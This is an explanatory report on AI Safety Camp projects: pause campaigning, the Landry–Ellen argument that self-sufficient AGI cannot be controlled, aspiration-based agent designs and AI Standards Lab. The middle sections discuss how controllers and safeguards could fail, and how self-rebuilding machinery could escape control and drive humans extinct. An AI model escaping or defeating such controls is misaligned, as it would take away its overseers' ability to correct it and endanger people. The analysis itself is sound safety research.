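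Chips are an obvious target for regulation because the largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised ones, which only a few companies can design or manufacture. Governments could therefore control chips much more easily than software. Petillo gave Haimes a related reason for intervening at the training stage. One training run can produce many new abilities, each ability makes many products possible, and each product has effects on society that nobody can fully predict. By acting on the training run, a government would deal with a handful of companies instead of thousands of later problems. Petillo admitted that this would hold back the good effects along with the bad.

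Its threshold would have been hard to defend. GPT-4 was nineteen months old when the camp published the proposal, and companies had already trained larger models. Petillo also pointed out that a limit on computing power can go out of date, because better algorithms and further training after the main run can improve a model without exceeding the limit. PauseAI had responded by staying vague about exactly what it wants to slow down. Vagueness can work for a campaign, but a treaty needs a definite limit, and a good white paper would have had to propose one. The project had no lead in October and no result the next year, so it almost certainly didn't run.

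#### A million viewers a week

The Stop AI project aimed to show one million people a week a series of video ads, each between 30 seconds and a minute long. Some would feature famous people or AI experts explaining why AI is a serious problem, and others would feature teachers, nurses, construction workers and faith leaders explaining why they wanted to stop it. Each ad would link to a regular online call, where people could sign up for a protest, donate, record an ad of their own or invite three people to the next call.

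If a million people saw the ads, one in a thousand followed the link, and one in ten of those attended, the ads would bring 100 people to each call. The invitations were supposed to multiply that number. But for the calls to keep growing without more ads, over a third of the people invited would have to attend and then each invite three others, which is a lot to expect of strangers who have just watched a short video.

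A year later, the camp reported work that was more modest and done more in person. A team made short videos and tweets about the risks that AI companies cause, gave presentations, and handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months. The members said they had talked to thousands of people. This was probably the Stop AI project, given the subject, the videos and the group's presence in the city. The summary gives no viewing figures to compare with the original target, and no count of how many people on the street joined anything. But a conversation with a stranger probably does more than a few seconds of video, and thousands of conversations is a fair amount of work for volunteers.

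### AISC11: what the teams planned

The camp published the AISC10 outputs more than four months after that edition ended. As of early October 2026, it doesn't appear to have published anything similar for AISC11, the latest edition, which so far has plans and a few signs of activity but no results to assess.

#### A model of the way to a treaty

Petillo's project was a system dynamics model of how the world might arrive at a treaty pausing AI development. Such models represent quantities that rise or fall over time and the feedback loops that connect them. For example, growing public concern might lead people to write more letters to politicians, who become more willing to speak, which brings press coverage and more concern. Another loop could have the opposite effect if a modest new law reassures people and they stop writing. Mapping the loops together lets a team look for leverage points,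 where a small change has a large effect. Petillo wanted the finished model to show PauseAI and its allies how their different roles fit together.

Petillo's comments to Haimes a few months earlier help explain the choice of a treaty as the end point. He was responding to the common objection that a short pause would be useless because safety research wouldn't catch up in six months. He said that even a five-minute pause, if governments really enforced it, would reveal a great deal about the world, because the major powers would have had to talk to each other, experts to find ways to check compliance, and politicians to win support from their voters. He cares more about those preparations than about the pause itself. So a model that works backwards from a treaty could be useful even to someone who doubts that a treaty is the best goal.

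With this method, the modellers' assumptions can be mistaken for findings. For example, the modellers have to decide how strongly letters affect politicians, and the best available evidence may be an anecdote about ten letters. Without better data, campaigners can use the model to notice a loop they had overlooked, but not to estimate how likely a treaty is.

#### Testing messages on the public

Ananthi Al Ramiah's project started from criticism of mass movements for AI safety. Her proposal in AI Safety Camp's AISC11 announcement cited the writer Anton Leicht, who warns that such a movement could look like a fake grassroots campaign, come under its funders' control or make incoherent demands. The team would first study earlier campaigns about technology, including those for car safety and net neutrality, to see when public pressure worked, and then run survey experiments.

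In a survey experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into groups, show each group a different message, and then ask everyone the same questions. One group might read about chatbots harming teenagers, another about human extinction, and a third nothing. Because the groups are random, a clear difference in their answers must come from the messages. The team intended to look for wording that increases demand for responsible use of AI without making the speaker less credible. Measuring credibility is important because a frightening message could win support for a rule and also convince people that the campaigner exaggerates.

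This was the only AISC11 project in the stream meant to produce experimental evidence about persuasion, and its final product was to be a practical guide for campaigners and funders. But a survey can only capture what people say right after reading a paragraph, and many of them will have forgotten it by the time there is a petition to sign. The proposal was about how organisations deploy AI rather than a pause, though one team member saw a connection. Erik Leklem, who was moving from a US government career in national security into AI safety, commented under Ellen's fundraiser for AISC12 that the project was about designing mass movements and that he wanted to contribute to slowing AI development. His comment shows that the team was at work in early 2026.

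#### Videos, critiques and coalitions

Dr Waku wanted to gain the first 1,000 subscribers for his short-video channel and find a way of working that could keep it going after the camp. He told applicants on AI Safety Camp's page that the hard parts are choosing topics and writing scripts, and that he wanted everyone to try both. He expected to pay an outside editor. Subscriber numbers are public, so success will be easier to check than for most projects in the stream, although subscribing doesn't necessarily mean that someone has changed their mind.

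Ellen's own project, the writers' circle, was for people who habitually check facts and cite sources. Each member would write a long article on how AI companies overlook continuing safety failures, and the others would give feedback. Ellen wanted the articles to address people outside the AI risk community.

The coalition project, led by someone called Finn, put Ellen's idea of an alliance into practice. Its team would contact hundreds of people and organisations already campaigning against harms from AI, including artists, teachers and religious leaders, and try to form a united front. The work was mostly finding addresses and sending messages, and "can listen well" was among the few requirements. Uniting these groups is probably harder than getting replies from them. An illustrator may want payment for her pictures and a teacher may want chatbots out of the classroom, and both could get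 what they want while companies go on building more powerful models. Leicht's warning about incoherent demands applies to such a coalition.

Stop AI's search for local organisers was the most confrontational project of the edition. According to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026), the group's founders met through PauseAI, which doesn't allow direct action, and shared an interest in civil resistance. The camp's alumni include one founder of Stop AI and two people who took jobs at PauseAI. It isn't clear whether the AISC11 project ran. The camp announced it with the others in November 2025, but by March 2026 the camp's page listed only four projects under the heading about not building what we can't control, and this one was missing. The lead may have withdrawn it or failed to find a team.

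### How much of it is campaigning

The three editions included plans for 19 Stop/Pause projects, counting the ten that the organisers probably had in mind for AISC11. In the table below, research projects investigate limits on AI or ways of achieving them. Legal and engineering projects produce a rule, a design or teaching material about the law. Campaigning projects involve persuasion, recruitment and organising.

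| Edition | Research about a pause | Legal or engineering work | Campaigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISC9 | Messages to Congress | Design domains; litigation and data disclosure | Journalism on misuse |
| AISC10 | White paper on a training pause | Course on AI law | Growing PauseAI; PauseAI lobbying and communication; Stop AI mobilisation |
| AISC11 | Treaty model; survey experiments; market in training permits | Governance protocol for AI agents; reducing emotional harm from chatbots | Short videos; writers' circle; coalition outreach; Stop AI organising; consumer leverage |
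| **Total** | **5** | **5** | **9** |

Some of these projects could go in another column. Growing PauseAI and the lobbying project both involved research, but they count as campaigning here because they produced plans for one campaign group. The survey experiments count as research, even though campaigners would use the results and the subject is broader than a pause. If those three were moved, campaigning would still be the largest category or tied for largest.

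Campaigning has also become more common, rising from a quarter of these projects in AISC9 to half of the ten in AISC11. Only five of the 19 projects have a published report or a reported outcome: the study of messages to Congress, the data-disclosure proposal, the course on AI law, Growing PauseAI and the San Francisco campaign. Of these, only the data-disclosure project is known to have put a proposal before a regulator. One of its team members had just written a thesis on the relevant law.

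## Is the argument that AGI cannot be controlled sound?

The argument gives a good reason to worry about what self-sustaining machines might turn into over centuries, but it doesn't prove that nobody could control them. Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, developed it. Remmelt Ellen, who calls Landry his mentor, has spent years explaining it to AI safety researchers. His main account is the 2023 essay *The Control Problem*. Ellen leaves out the formal reasoning for brevity and credits Landry with all the technical arguments.

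### The five premises

By "AGI", Ellen means "self-sufficient learning machinery", a set of connected artificial parts that learns, acts in many areas and no longer needs people to operate, maintain or replace any of it. Even a program that did every office job in the world wouldn't qualify if people still built and repaired its data centres, though a fully automated economy would, from the mines to the chip factories. By "safe" he means only that the machinery doesn't cause human extinction over the following decades or centuries.

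The argument then needs five premises:

1. Self-sufficient machinery has to keep making new parts and learning new code, so its parts and code vary over time.
2. Variants whose effects help them to last or to get copied become more common.
3. The conditions that artificial parts need conflict with the conditions that living things need.
4. To stop harmful variants from spreading, a controller has to detect their effects, model and simulate where those effects lead, compare the results with some standard of safety, and correct them.
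5. The possible effects outgrow the controller's capacity to do this.

Ellen concludes that the machinery would slowly change the planet to suit itself until people could no longer live there. He calls this substrate-needs convergence, where "substrate" means the physical material something is made of.

Suppose that machines run a chain of chip factories, and one batch of sensors under-reports leaks of a toxic coolant. Factories with those sensors stop less often for repairs, so they produce more. The planning software copies its most productive factories, faulty sensors included, and after many rounds most of them leak, though no person or program was aiming for this. Ellen's argument is about unplanned side effects like these, so it would apply even to an AI with good intentions. It differs from instrumental convergence, the better-known argument that an AI with almost any goal would plan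 to acquire resources because resources help with most goals.

Ellen adds that the controller can make matters worse by removing the harmful variants it can detect and leaving the ones it can't, much as a pesticide leaves the resistant insects to breed.

### Do the parts have to vary?

Selection requires variation, and engineers are very good at preventing variation in digital information. If a computer stores three copies of each bit and uses the majority value, and each copy has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the stored bit will be wrong about three times in a million. With five copies, it will be wrong about once in a hundred million. More elaborate codes do better with fewer extra bits. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The Control Problem* argued that such codes could keep an aligned AI from becoming corrupted, but agreed that containing an increasingly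 intelligent AI against its will is risky.

Ellen answers that correcting flipped bits is a simple problem with one clear right answer. It is harder to correct a neural network's false beliefs or the combined effects of thousands of automated factories, because no stored original shows what the correct state would be. He also points out that perfect copies of hardware aren't feasible, and that a learning system routinely changes its own code.

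He is right about that, so the premise holds for the machinery as a whole, but the objection does narrow it. The machinery could keep the code containing its goals and safety checks unchanged for a very long time while everything else changed. Control would then depend on whether the controller had the capacity to recognise a new danger in the changed parts using a fixed set of checks.

### Would selection beat design?

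Something decides which factory designs to copy, and if it is intelligent, it can refuse to copy the dangerous ones, just as a dog breeder can refuse to breed from an aggressive dog.

Ellen replies that selection also works through effects that the intelligent party doesn't notice. His example is toxoplasma, a parasite that infects a rat's brain and removes its fear of the smell of cats. A cat eats the rat, and the parasite reproduces in the cat. The rat's far greater intelligence doesn't protect it. Ellen notes that toxoplasma has also infected about 30% of people, who are more intelligent still. However, most carriers hardly notice it, so humanity has never tried very hard to eradicate it. Humanity did eradicate smallpox, which killed huge numbers of people.

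A commenter called Mitchell, who debated the essay with Ellen at length, offered a case of deliberate restraint. The Hindu majority in India could eat its cattle but has declined to for a very long time. Mitchell suggested that a civilisation of machines could have a similar taboo against exploiting the Earth. Ellen gave several reasons for rejecting the comparison:

- Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is short in evolutionary terms.
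- Cows need almost the same environment as people do.
- Some people in India do slaughter or export cows, whereas the machines would need nearly perfect restraint.

The point about time, which treats 4,000 years as short, can be reconciled with Landry's estimate that self-sufficient machinery would cause extinction across the ecosystem in less than 500 years, because Ellen expects machines to reproduce in days to months. At one generation a month, they would go through 6,000 generations in 500 years, while people have had about 160 in the 4,000 years of Hinduism. The demand for nearly perfect restraint is weaker. A city doesn't need every resident to be honest if it can catch enough of the thieves, and a restrained majority of machines might be able to stop the others.

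How much the machines compete should also matter. If a hundred automated companies compete for the same minerals, the least scrupulous designs may spread quickly, whereas if one planner approves every design, selection has much less variation to act on. Ellen thinks the distinction between one AGI and many doesn't hold, because machines can swap parts, copy code exactly and join up over long distances. Those abilities make the machines hard to count, but they don't show that competition would be equally fierce under every arrangement.

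It is almost a truism that variants which last will be the ones around later. But the argument also depends on this process overpowering deliberate design, and Ellen supports that claim with analogies and general considerations. Landry's figure of 500 years has the same kind of support. Ellen lists reasons why machine evolution would be fast, such as quick reproduction and the reuse of functions people have already built, but he doesn't calculate a number of years from them.

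### Do machines need a world that would kill us?

Ellen's main example is temperature. Silicon melts only above 1,400°C, while finished chips compute best when very cold. Human cells burn at one extreme and freeze at the other. Machines would also tolerate places with little oxygen or water, and sometimes work better in them.

The heat in chip factories doesn't harm people in nearby towns, because it stays in the furnace. The conflict between what machines and humans need becomes deadly only if the machinery spreads so far that everyone has to live in the conditions it needs. Ellen expects it to spread, since variants that take more resources can make more copies of themselves. So the conflict over needs is a reason to expect extinction only if selection favours growth without limit.

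Mitchell pointed out that the machines have the rest of the solar system to use. Ellen compared this to hoping that an invasive species in Australia will decide to move to another island. He argued that no decision covers the whole population, leaving takes a lot of resources, and those that stay behind multiply. This is a good answer if nobody can coordinate the machines, but that assumption is part of what Ellen has to prove.

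Mitchell also suggested symbiosis, in which two kinds of life come to depend on each other. Ellen doubts it, because machines that do every job better than people would gain nothing from keeping people around. One reader of a related post objected that this merely restates the ordinary alignment problem. Everyone in the field agrees that an AI with no use for people might not keep them alive unless it cared about them. They disagree about whether anyone can build an AI that cares about people and keeps caring, and the uselessness of humans has no bearing on that.

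### How much does a controller have to track?

The argument depends mostly on its last two premises. Ellen thinks a controller must fall behind because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might affect each other. If any group of parts might have a joint effect, there are 2ⁿ subsets to consider, including single parts and the empty set.

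| Parts | Pairs | Subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 780 | About 1.1 trillion |

When the number of parts doubles from 10 to 20, the number of pairs roughly quadruples and the number of subsets grows about a thousandfold. A controller that only doubled its capacity would fall further behind. Ellen argues that greater intelligence needs more information-processing parts, which bring new interactions, so adding intelligence wouldn't obviously help.

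This shows that no controller could check every combination, but a controller may not need to. Suppose an engineer divides the 20 parts into four modules of five and lets each pair of modules communicate only through one fixed connection. There are ten pairs inside each module and six connections between modules, so the engineer has 46 things to check instead of 190. Software engineers and aircraft designers work this way because otherwise nobody could understand the whole system.

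Physical modules leak, as Ellen would say. They share heat, power and air, and in a well-known attack on computer memory, a program changes data it has no access to by repeatedly reading the neighbouring rows. Ellen also appeals to chaos, the tendency of tiny disturbances in some systems to grow into large ones. But a thermostat can keep a room at 20°C by measuring and correcting only the temperature. It doesn't track any of the roughly 10²⁷ air molecules in the room, and it works even though nobody can forecast next month's weather.

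Ellen anticipates this reply. He calls the example of temperature misleading, because machines would need and produce countless other conditions that nobody knows to measure. The history of CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, gives him some support. Companies sold them for decades before scientists worked out in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. But governments then agreed to phase them out, so in this case the controller noticed the danger late but still had time to act. A faster and larger industrial system might leave less time.

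Landry and Ellen's case is incomplete here. In *The Control Problem*, Ellen correctly says the question is whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary. He lists many possible limits on how much control is possible, from sensor noise to processor delays, mostly as questions for academics to investigate, but he never estimates how much is necessary. If a controller can manage a million effects, including the only thousand that could kill everyone, it doesn't matter that it can't manage a trillion others.

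#### Bushnaq and Pope

Lucius Bushnaq, an alignment researcher who had taken part in the camp's sixth edition, discussed the argument with Ellen and Landry in a shared document. By Ellen's account, Bushnaq thought that a superintelligent AI would be powerful enough to control any of its own effects that evolution could act on. Ellen replied that an AI's interactions exceed its capacity to control them. If Bushnaq meant every effect, Ellen has the stronger argument. But an AI only has to control the effects that could add up to something deadly, and the mismatch doesn't show that there are too many of those to control.

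Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, also failed to persuade Ellen, who says Pope's objections depended on modelling AGI as a set of internal agents that someone could track. If danger always came from an identifiable agent with a plan, a controller could watch the agents and ignore most other interactions. Ellen considers this assumption shaky, and the leaking factories show why he might be right, since no agent in the story intends the leak. But testing the groundwater would reveal the leak without any knowledge of agents.

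These two objections are hard to discuss further because Ellen's short summaries may not represent them fairly. Bushnaq later wrote that he hadn't found Landry's arguments convincing and couldn't get his reasons across to Ellen, but he didn't repeat them. Ellen complained, reasonably, that a statement of disbelief isn't an argument.

#### Safeguards that all have to fail

Mitchell proposed the classic engineering solution of using many safeguards, so that a disaster happens only if all of them fail at once. If three independent safeguards each fail once in a hundred years, the chance that all three fail in a given year is one in a million.

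Ellen accepts this method for aircraft software, where conditions are fairly stable and engineers know what they have to protect. But he thinks it would fail for machinery that keeps rebuilding itself in ways its designers never considered. This is probably his best reply to any of the objections. The figure of one in a million depends on the safeguards failing independently, and a single new design might defeat all three. That is a reason to expect the safeguards to be less reliable than calculated, but it doesn't follow that they must fail.

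Mitchell finally asked what about the real world would defeat every possible mind, however good its control theory, when it would be easy to describe toy worlds in which control succeeds. Ellen repeated that a system can control only a tiny part of its external effects. A reader of the exchange told him that this seemed "more asserted than proven". Ellen has since restated the point in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* (2025), writing that evolution acts through all the physical interactions of the system's parts, while a control algorithm runs only in the digital processing. That is true, but an autopilot has the same limitation and usually keeps an aeroplane flying, even though it reads only a few instruments while the air acts on the plane's whole surface.

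### Impossible, or only unproven?

People who defend the argument move between claims of very different strength. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to a series of posts on the theory, makes the strongest claim, that a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life is "impossible in principle". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a much more modest one, that nobody has rigorously established that the control problem is solvable. Ellen quotes Yampolskiy with approval, and in his own essay makes two further claims, which he carefully distinguishes.

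| Claim | What would establish it | Current standing |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction becomes certain in the long run | A proof that deadly changes win against any method of control | Unproven, and the premises don't yet add up to it |
| Nobody can guarantee that the risk of extinction stays below an acceptable level | A proof that no method could give a valid upper limit | Plausible but unproven |
| Nobody has shown that control is possible | The lack of any rigorous demonstration | Probably true |

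Ellen calls the claim about guarantees "uncontainability". The claim doesn't imply that extinction is certain, or even likely. Nobody can give a valid statistical guarantee that humanity will avoid nuclear war for the next 300 years, but nuclear war may still never happen.

Given unlimited time, extinction is certain only if the risk doesn't fall fast enough. Suppose the machinery has a 1% chance of causing extinction in each century. The chance that people survive is about 95% after 500 years and 37% after 10,000 years, and it keeps falling towards zero. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every century, because the controllers learn from experience, the chance of surviving forever is about 98%. Ellen would say that the risk rises as the machinery grows, and he may be right. But to show that extinction is certain, he would have to prove that the risk can't fall in this way.

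Those who say that alignment is possible in principle often have no better evidence. In *What do you mean with 'alignment is solvable in principle'?* (2025), Ellen listed analogies he kept hearing, for example that humans can align with other humans, that language models mostly do what people want, and that engineers have solved other problems that looked impossible. None of these shows that machinery that rebuilds itself could stay safe for centuries. A commenter on the 2023 essay had argued that humans prove alignment is possible, because they represent values such as happiness and act on them. Others replied that people can't modify themselves nearly as much as an AGI could, and often abandon the values they grew up with.

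Yampolskiy argues that computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before investing in it. But engineers have often had to build something before anyone could prove it would work, and Ellen himself mentions that flight once looked impossible. He prefers the comparison with perpetual motion, which inventors pursued for centuries although the laws of physics forbid it. Another commenter pointed out that researchers had either proved the problems in Ellen's historical examples impossible or solved relaxed versions of them. One example is a theorem that a database spread over many computers can't both answer every request and always give consistent answers when the network between the computers breaks. Companies still run such databases everywhere, because they can choose which of the two to give up. Even if perfect control of AGI is proved impossible, a relaxed version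 might likewise be possible and good enough.

A permanent ban, as opposed to a pause, follows most directly from the claim that extinction is certain. Mitchell told Ellen that Ellen's considerations supported "practical unsolvability" at best, and that he would use them to call AGI unwise rather than logically unsafe. Ellen answered that practical unsolvability would be enough to justify restricting AI companies, so by his own account the case for restriction doesn't depend on extinction being certain.

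The machinery in the argument also differs from the AI that companies are building. An AGI in the usual sense could depend on human miners, electricians and chip engineers for decades, and the argument wouldn't apply until the AGI stopped depending on them. Ellen thinks economic pressure will push people out of one job after another until nobody is left in the supply chain. This prediction depends on what companies and governments do, and a law requiring human workers in certain jobs could make it wrong.

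### The attempt to turn it into mathematics

In an essay Ellen had shared, Landry appealed to the halting problem and Rice's theorem, two results about the limits of computation. Rice's theorem says that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. So no method can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, replied that such results are at best an allegory for Landry's argument. An engineer doesn't have to judge every possible program. She can write one she can verify and refuse to run those she isn't sure about. That might make the system slower or less capable than a careless competitor's, but it would not make safety impossible.

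Landry and Ellen evidently saw that they needed mathematics of their own. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, an AISC9 project description, acknowledges that nobody had yet proved the claim in mathematical notation from sound premises. Landry had formalised his reasoning in computer programs and an analytical language of his own, which other researchers couldn't easily check. The project, led by Ellen, would translate that reasoning into mathematical notation.

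Anders Sandberg, a researcher known in Oxford for working in almost any academic field, joined after five conversations with Landry. Conveying the idea to him took eight hours. They arrived at a toy model, a deliberately simple system that allows exact proofs. It represents the AGI and the system meant to align it as binary functions, which turn one string of zeros and ones into another. The functions differ in complexity, measured by the size of the circuit needed to compute them, and in "hashiness", which is how thoroughly they mix up the information they receive.

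The name comes from hash functions, which programmers use to scramble data. Changing a single input bit changes about half the output bits, with no visible pattern. Suppose a controller wants ten output bits to take particular values. It can set them directly if the function copies each input bit to the output, but if the function is a good hash, it can only guess. That takes about 1,024 tries on average for ten bits and about a million for 20. Feedback doesn't help, because a near miss provides no information about what to try next. Sandberg wanted to find out when a controller can still keep the AGI's output within the desired range as the functions become more complex and more thoroughly mixed.

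This form of the argument is much better than the prose version, because a mathematician could find a definite mistake in it. A theorem of this kind could show that controllers of a certain size fail for functions above a certain hashiness. Someone would then have to show that the effects of self-sufficient machinery are that hashy in the respects that matter for human survival. A thermostat works because more heating reliably makes a room warmer. If the machinery affects air, water and food as regularly as that, feedback can work. If its effects are more like a hash, Landry and Ellen's argument is strong. Engineers can also influence which is the case, since they can choose designs that behave predictably.

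The model covers only half of the argument. The team planned to start with the lack of a guarantee and add the convergence on extinction later. In January 2024, Ellen reported that Sandberg and two mathematicians were working on the model, and the team aimed to draft at least one paper by that April. A year later, Ellen still mentioned his support for research by Sandberg and colleagues. The objections from Bushnaq, Pope, Christiano and Mitchell all concern the prose version of the argument.

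Two grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the project. Ellen mentioned elsewhere that Landry had received $170,000 from the fund, and cited the money and Sandberg's interest to critics who wanted an outside sign that the work was serious. A funder and a respected researcher thought the idea worth investigating, but their interest does little to confirm it.

The team asked volunteers not to look for flaws until they had understood the model, and admitted that it couldn't give good evidence in advance that the effort would be worthwhile. The request is understandable after many frustrating conversations, and the team did want people to check the mathematics for errors. But it would tend to attract already sympathetic volunteers, and the argument most needs scrutiny from a careful opponent.

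### Why so many researchers dismissed it

Christiano's reaction did the most damage to the argument's reputation. After what he called a light reading of Landry's essay, he wrote that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery". His main complaint was that Landry claimed it is "100% possible to know" that aligning AGI is "100% impossible", without giving an argument clear enough to support anything like that confidence. He also objected that Landry called an informal argument a proof and used terms that Christiano couldn't find defined anywhere. Christiano said he would be very interested in a real impossibility result, and that the next step was probably a clearer explanation.

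He also objected to the substance of the argument, saying that the long-term effects of AI systems are hard to predict because they change the world in complicated ways, but the same is true of having a child. Landry would have to explain why unpredictability rules out one and not the other. Ellen answered that a child needs the same kind of environment as everyone else and stops growing at adult size, while the machinery needs a different environment and keeps expanding. That is a real difference, but the argument then depends on the claims about conflicting needs and unlimited growth rather than on unpredictability, and the impossibility results don't support those claims.

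Ellen had some reason to feel that Christiano held him to a double standard, since few people demanded a proof when Christiano wrote that it "feels" as if it should be possible to avoid the worst kinds of misalignment. But a researcher who has a hunch and is trying to build something needs less evidence than one who says that every future attempt will fail. Ellen also compared Landry to Kurt Gödel, whose methods were unfamiliar to mathematicians when he showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Unlike Landry, Gödel published a full proof that other mathematicians could check.

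Readers' votes show a similar pattern, though they measure popularity, not truth. A follow-up post about selection in AGI had −4 points on LessWrong and 7 on the Effective Altruism Forum. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a March 2024 summary of the theory, had 11 on LessWrong.

Presentation probably explains part of the difference. Another summary, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, opened with the claim that any attempt to use AGI will eventually end all carbon-based life. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which Ellen helped to edit, opened with its writer declining to say whether the argument is true. The writer had become less sceptical after realising they had misunderstood the central claim, and wanted people to discuss the argument properly before accepting or rejecting it. Ellen later admitted that he should not have shared some of the earlier posts,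 because they were "not polished enough" and didn't guide readers through the reasoning. The series that begins with the 2024 summary includes a request that sceptical readers write down their objection, read on, and comment if it still stands at the end.

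## What became of the camp's other unorthodox research?

Apart from the work on the limits of control, the camp's unorthodox research has contributed to a new planning algorithm and an organisation that works on European standards. Other projects are unfinished or found little. Some of the research pursued unusual ideas, and some pursued ordinary ideas that hardly anyone was working on.

### Agents that aim for a range

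Most designs for AI agents give the agent a number to maximize. This goes wrong when the number leaves out something people care about. An agent told to fetch as many apples as it can has a reason to empty the shop, and a more capable agent would find more harmful ways to get apples.

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, argued in his AISC9 proposal *SatisfIA* that it is inherently unsafe for a powerful agent to maximise anything unless people are certain they have chosen exactly the right thing. He wanted to give agents target ranges instead, which he calls aspirations. For example, he might ask an AI butler for 100–150 ml of tea at 70–80°C, within ten minutes, for at most $1, and with at least a 95% chance of success. A maximising butler would make as much tea as it could, as fast and as cheaply as possible.

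The project's main result so far is an algorithm for meeting such goals, which Dima, Fischer and colleagues presented in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024). It keeps an agent's expected result (the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability) inside a chosen range. The guarantee holds if the range is achievable and the agent has a correct model of its surroundings.

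#### A trip to buy apples

*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, from a series of posts on the project, uses the example of an agent that shops for apples. The agent can walk to the market, take public transport or stay at home. Walking always gets it there, but public transport does so only two times out of three, and otherwise the agent comes home with nothing. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples.

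The post sets a single number as the target, but a range works much the same way. If the household wants between three and four apples on average, the agent first works out the lowest and highest average it could still reach after each first move.

| First move | Lowest average | Highest average | Can it meet the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| Public transport | 2 | 4 | Yes |
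| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | No |

A maximiser would walk and buy two packs, because that is the only way to get six apples. The agent with a range has more options. If it walks, it reaches the market with its target unchanged and can buy one pack every time, or two packs on up to a third of its trips, since that averages at most 3 + 3 × ⅓ = 4 apples.

If the agent takes public transport, it has to make up for the days when it never arrives. The middle of the household's range, 3.5, is three-quarters of the way from 2 to 4, the lowest and highest averages possible by public transport. So when the agent reaches the market, the algorithm centres a new range, 4.75 to 5.75, three-quarters of the way from 3 to 6. The agent meets this range by buying two packs between 58% and 92% of the time. With the failed journeys included, it averages between 3.17 and 3.83 apples, still inside the household's range.

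Sometimes no single action meets the target. If the household wanted an average of 1.2 to 1.8 apples, walking or taking public transport would bring too many, and staying at home would bring too few. The agent could then toss a coin, walk and buy one pack on heads, and stay at home on tails, for an average of 1.5.

The upper limit distinguishes this design from the older idea of satisficing, which means settling for a good enough result. A satisficer told to get at least three apples may still buy six.

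#### Where the safety comes from

Meeting an average doesn't make an agent safe. The shopping agent could also average 3.5 apples by getting as many as possible each morning with a probability of 7/12 and none otherwise. This is harmless with apples, but *Aspiration-based designs 2* points out that an agent told to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature could choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The project's algorithm therefore lets the agent choose moderate actions at each step, and the agent can use safety criteria to choose among them.

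One criterion, "disordering potential", uses entropy to measure how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause chaos. Entropy is zero when only one thing can happen. At the market, the agent has two options, each with a certain result, so the score is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. Walking has the same score because it always leads to the market. Public transport scores 1.10, which is 0.64 for the uncertain journey plus two-thirds of the market's 0.69. An agent using this criterion would lean towards walking, but Dima and colleagues don't want it to always pick the lowest score, because that would be another kind of optimising.

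The household might also prefer results that vary little from week to week. In that case, walking and buying one pack is the best plan, since it brings home exactly three apples every time. Public transport can meet the target on average and still leave the household with no apples on a third of the days.

The method also works for several quantities at once, for example when someone wants ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of possible steps from one situation to another, much more slowly than if the agent had to compare every complete plan. But a realistic world has too many situations for anyone to list.

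#### What stands in the way

The biggest obstacle is that companies don't build agents like this. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* assumes that engineers write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from the agent's knowledge of the world. This excludes agents that consist of one large neural network. Today's leading agents depend on such networks, which learn how to make decisions in training. The project also sets aside the possibility that an agent that doesn't maximise anything itself could get another system to maximise something.

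Heitzig and a colleague had first tried to train agents to aim for a target. According to *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, the method showed promise on multi-armed bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts, but fell short in more complex settings. Dima and colleagues mention early signs that learning can work when there is only one quantity to control.

Another AISC10 project was closer to current practice. Benjamin Kolb's team tested quantilisation, in which an agent ranks the actions that a cautious reference policy might take and picks at random from the best few per cent. The team compared this with the common approach of maximising a score minus a penalty for straying from the reference policy. In results published by AI Safety Camp, the team reported that quantilisation did better in both a conventional learning task and a language-model test.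 However, the team had trouble finding suitable tests and ended up with only these two.

#### How new was it, and did the camp matter?

Heitzig's project added a new algorithm to a neglected line of research. Satisficing is decades old, Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation in 2015, and another group had already used reinforcement learning to keep an agent's average results within a region. The project's algorithm is a planning method that guarantees this in a fixed number of steps.

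The idea didn't come from the camp. Heitzig had already moved from learning to planning, after discussions at an online conference and at FAR Labs and comments from Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher. In spring 2024, about a dozen people worked on the project for a few hours a week through AI Safety Camp and SPAR, the other research program that Tristan Williams had compared with the camp. The paper appeared that August and acknowledges both programs. This evidence comes from the project's own members, who don't say what they could have done without the camp. The camp probably provided some of the labour, but it isn't clear which of the paper's four authors, if any, it recruited.

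The project's website, SatisfIA, lists about 15 volunteers and includes an appeal for funding, which suggests that the paper didn't quickly bring in much money. Heitzig returned to lead another project in AISC11.

### AI Standards Lab

The European Union's AI Act sets out duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but states many of them in general terms. Technical standards are supposed to specify what a company must do. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements, so the people who write a standard can make a duty demanding or nearly empty.

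Ariel Gil, who took part in AISC8, wrote in a comment under Ellen's fundraiser that AI Standards Lab had started as a camp project. Gil guessed that otherwise getting a full-time job in the field would have taken at least a year longer and the EU standards would have been "a lot weaker". The organisers also count the Lab among the organisations that grew out of the camp.

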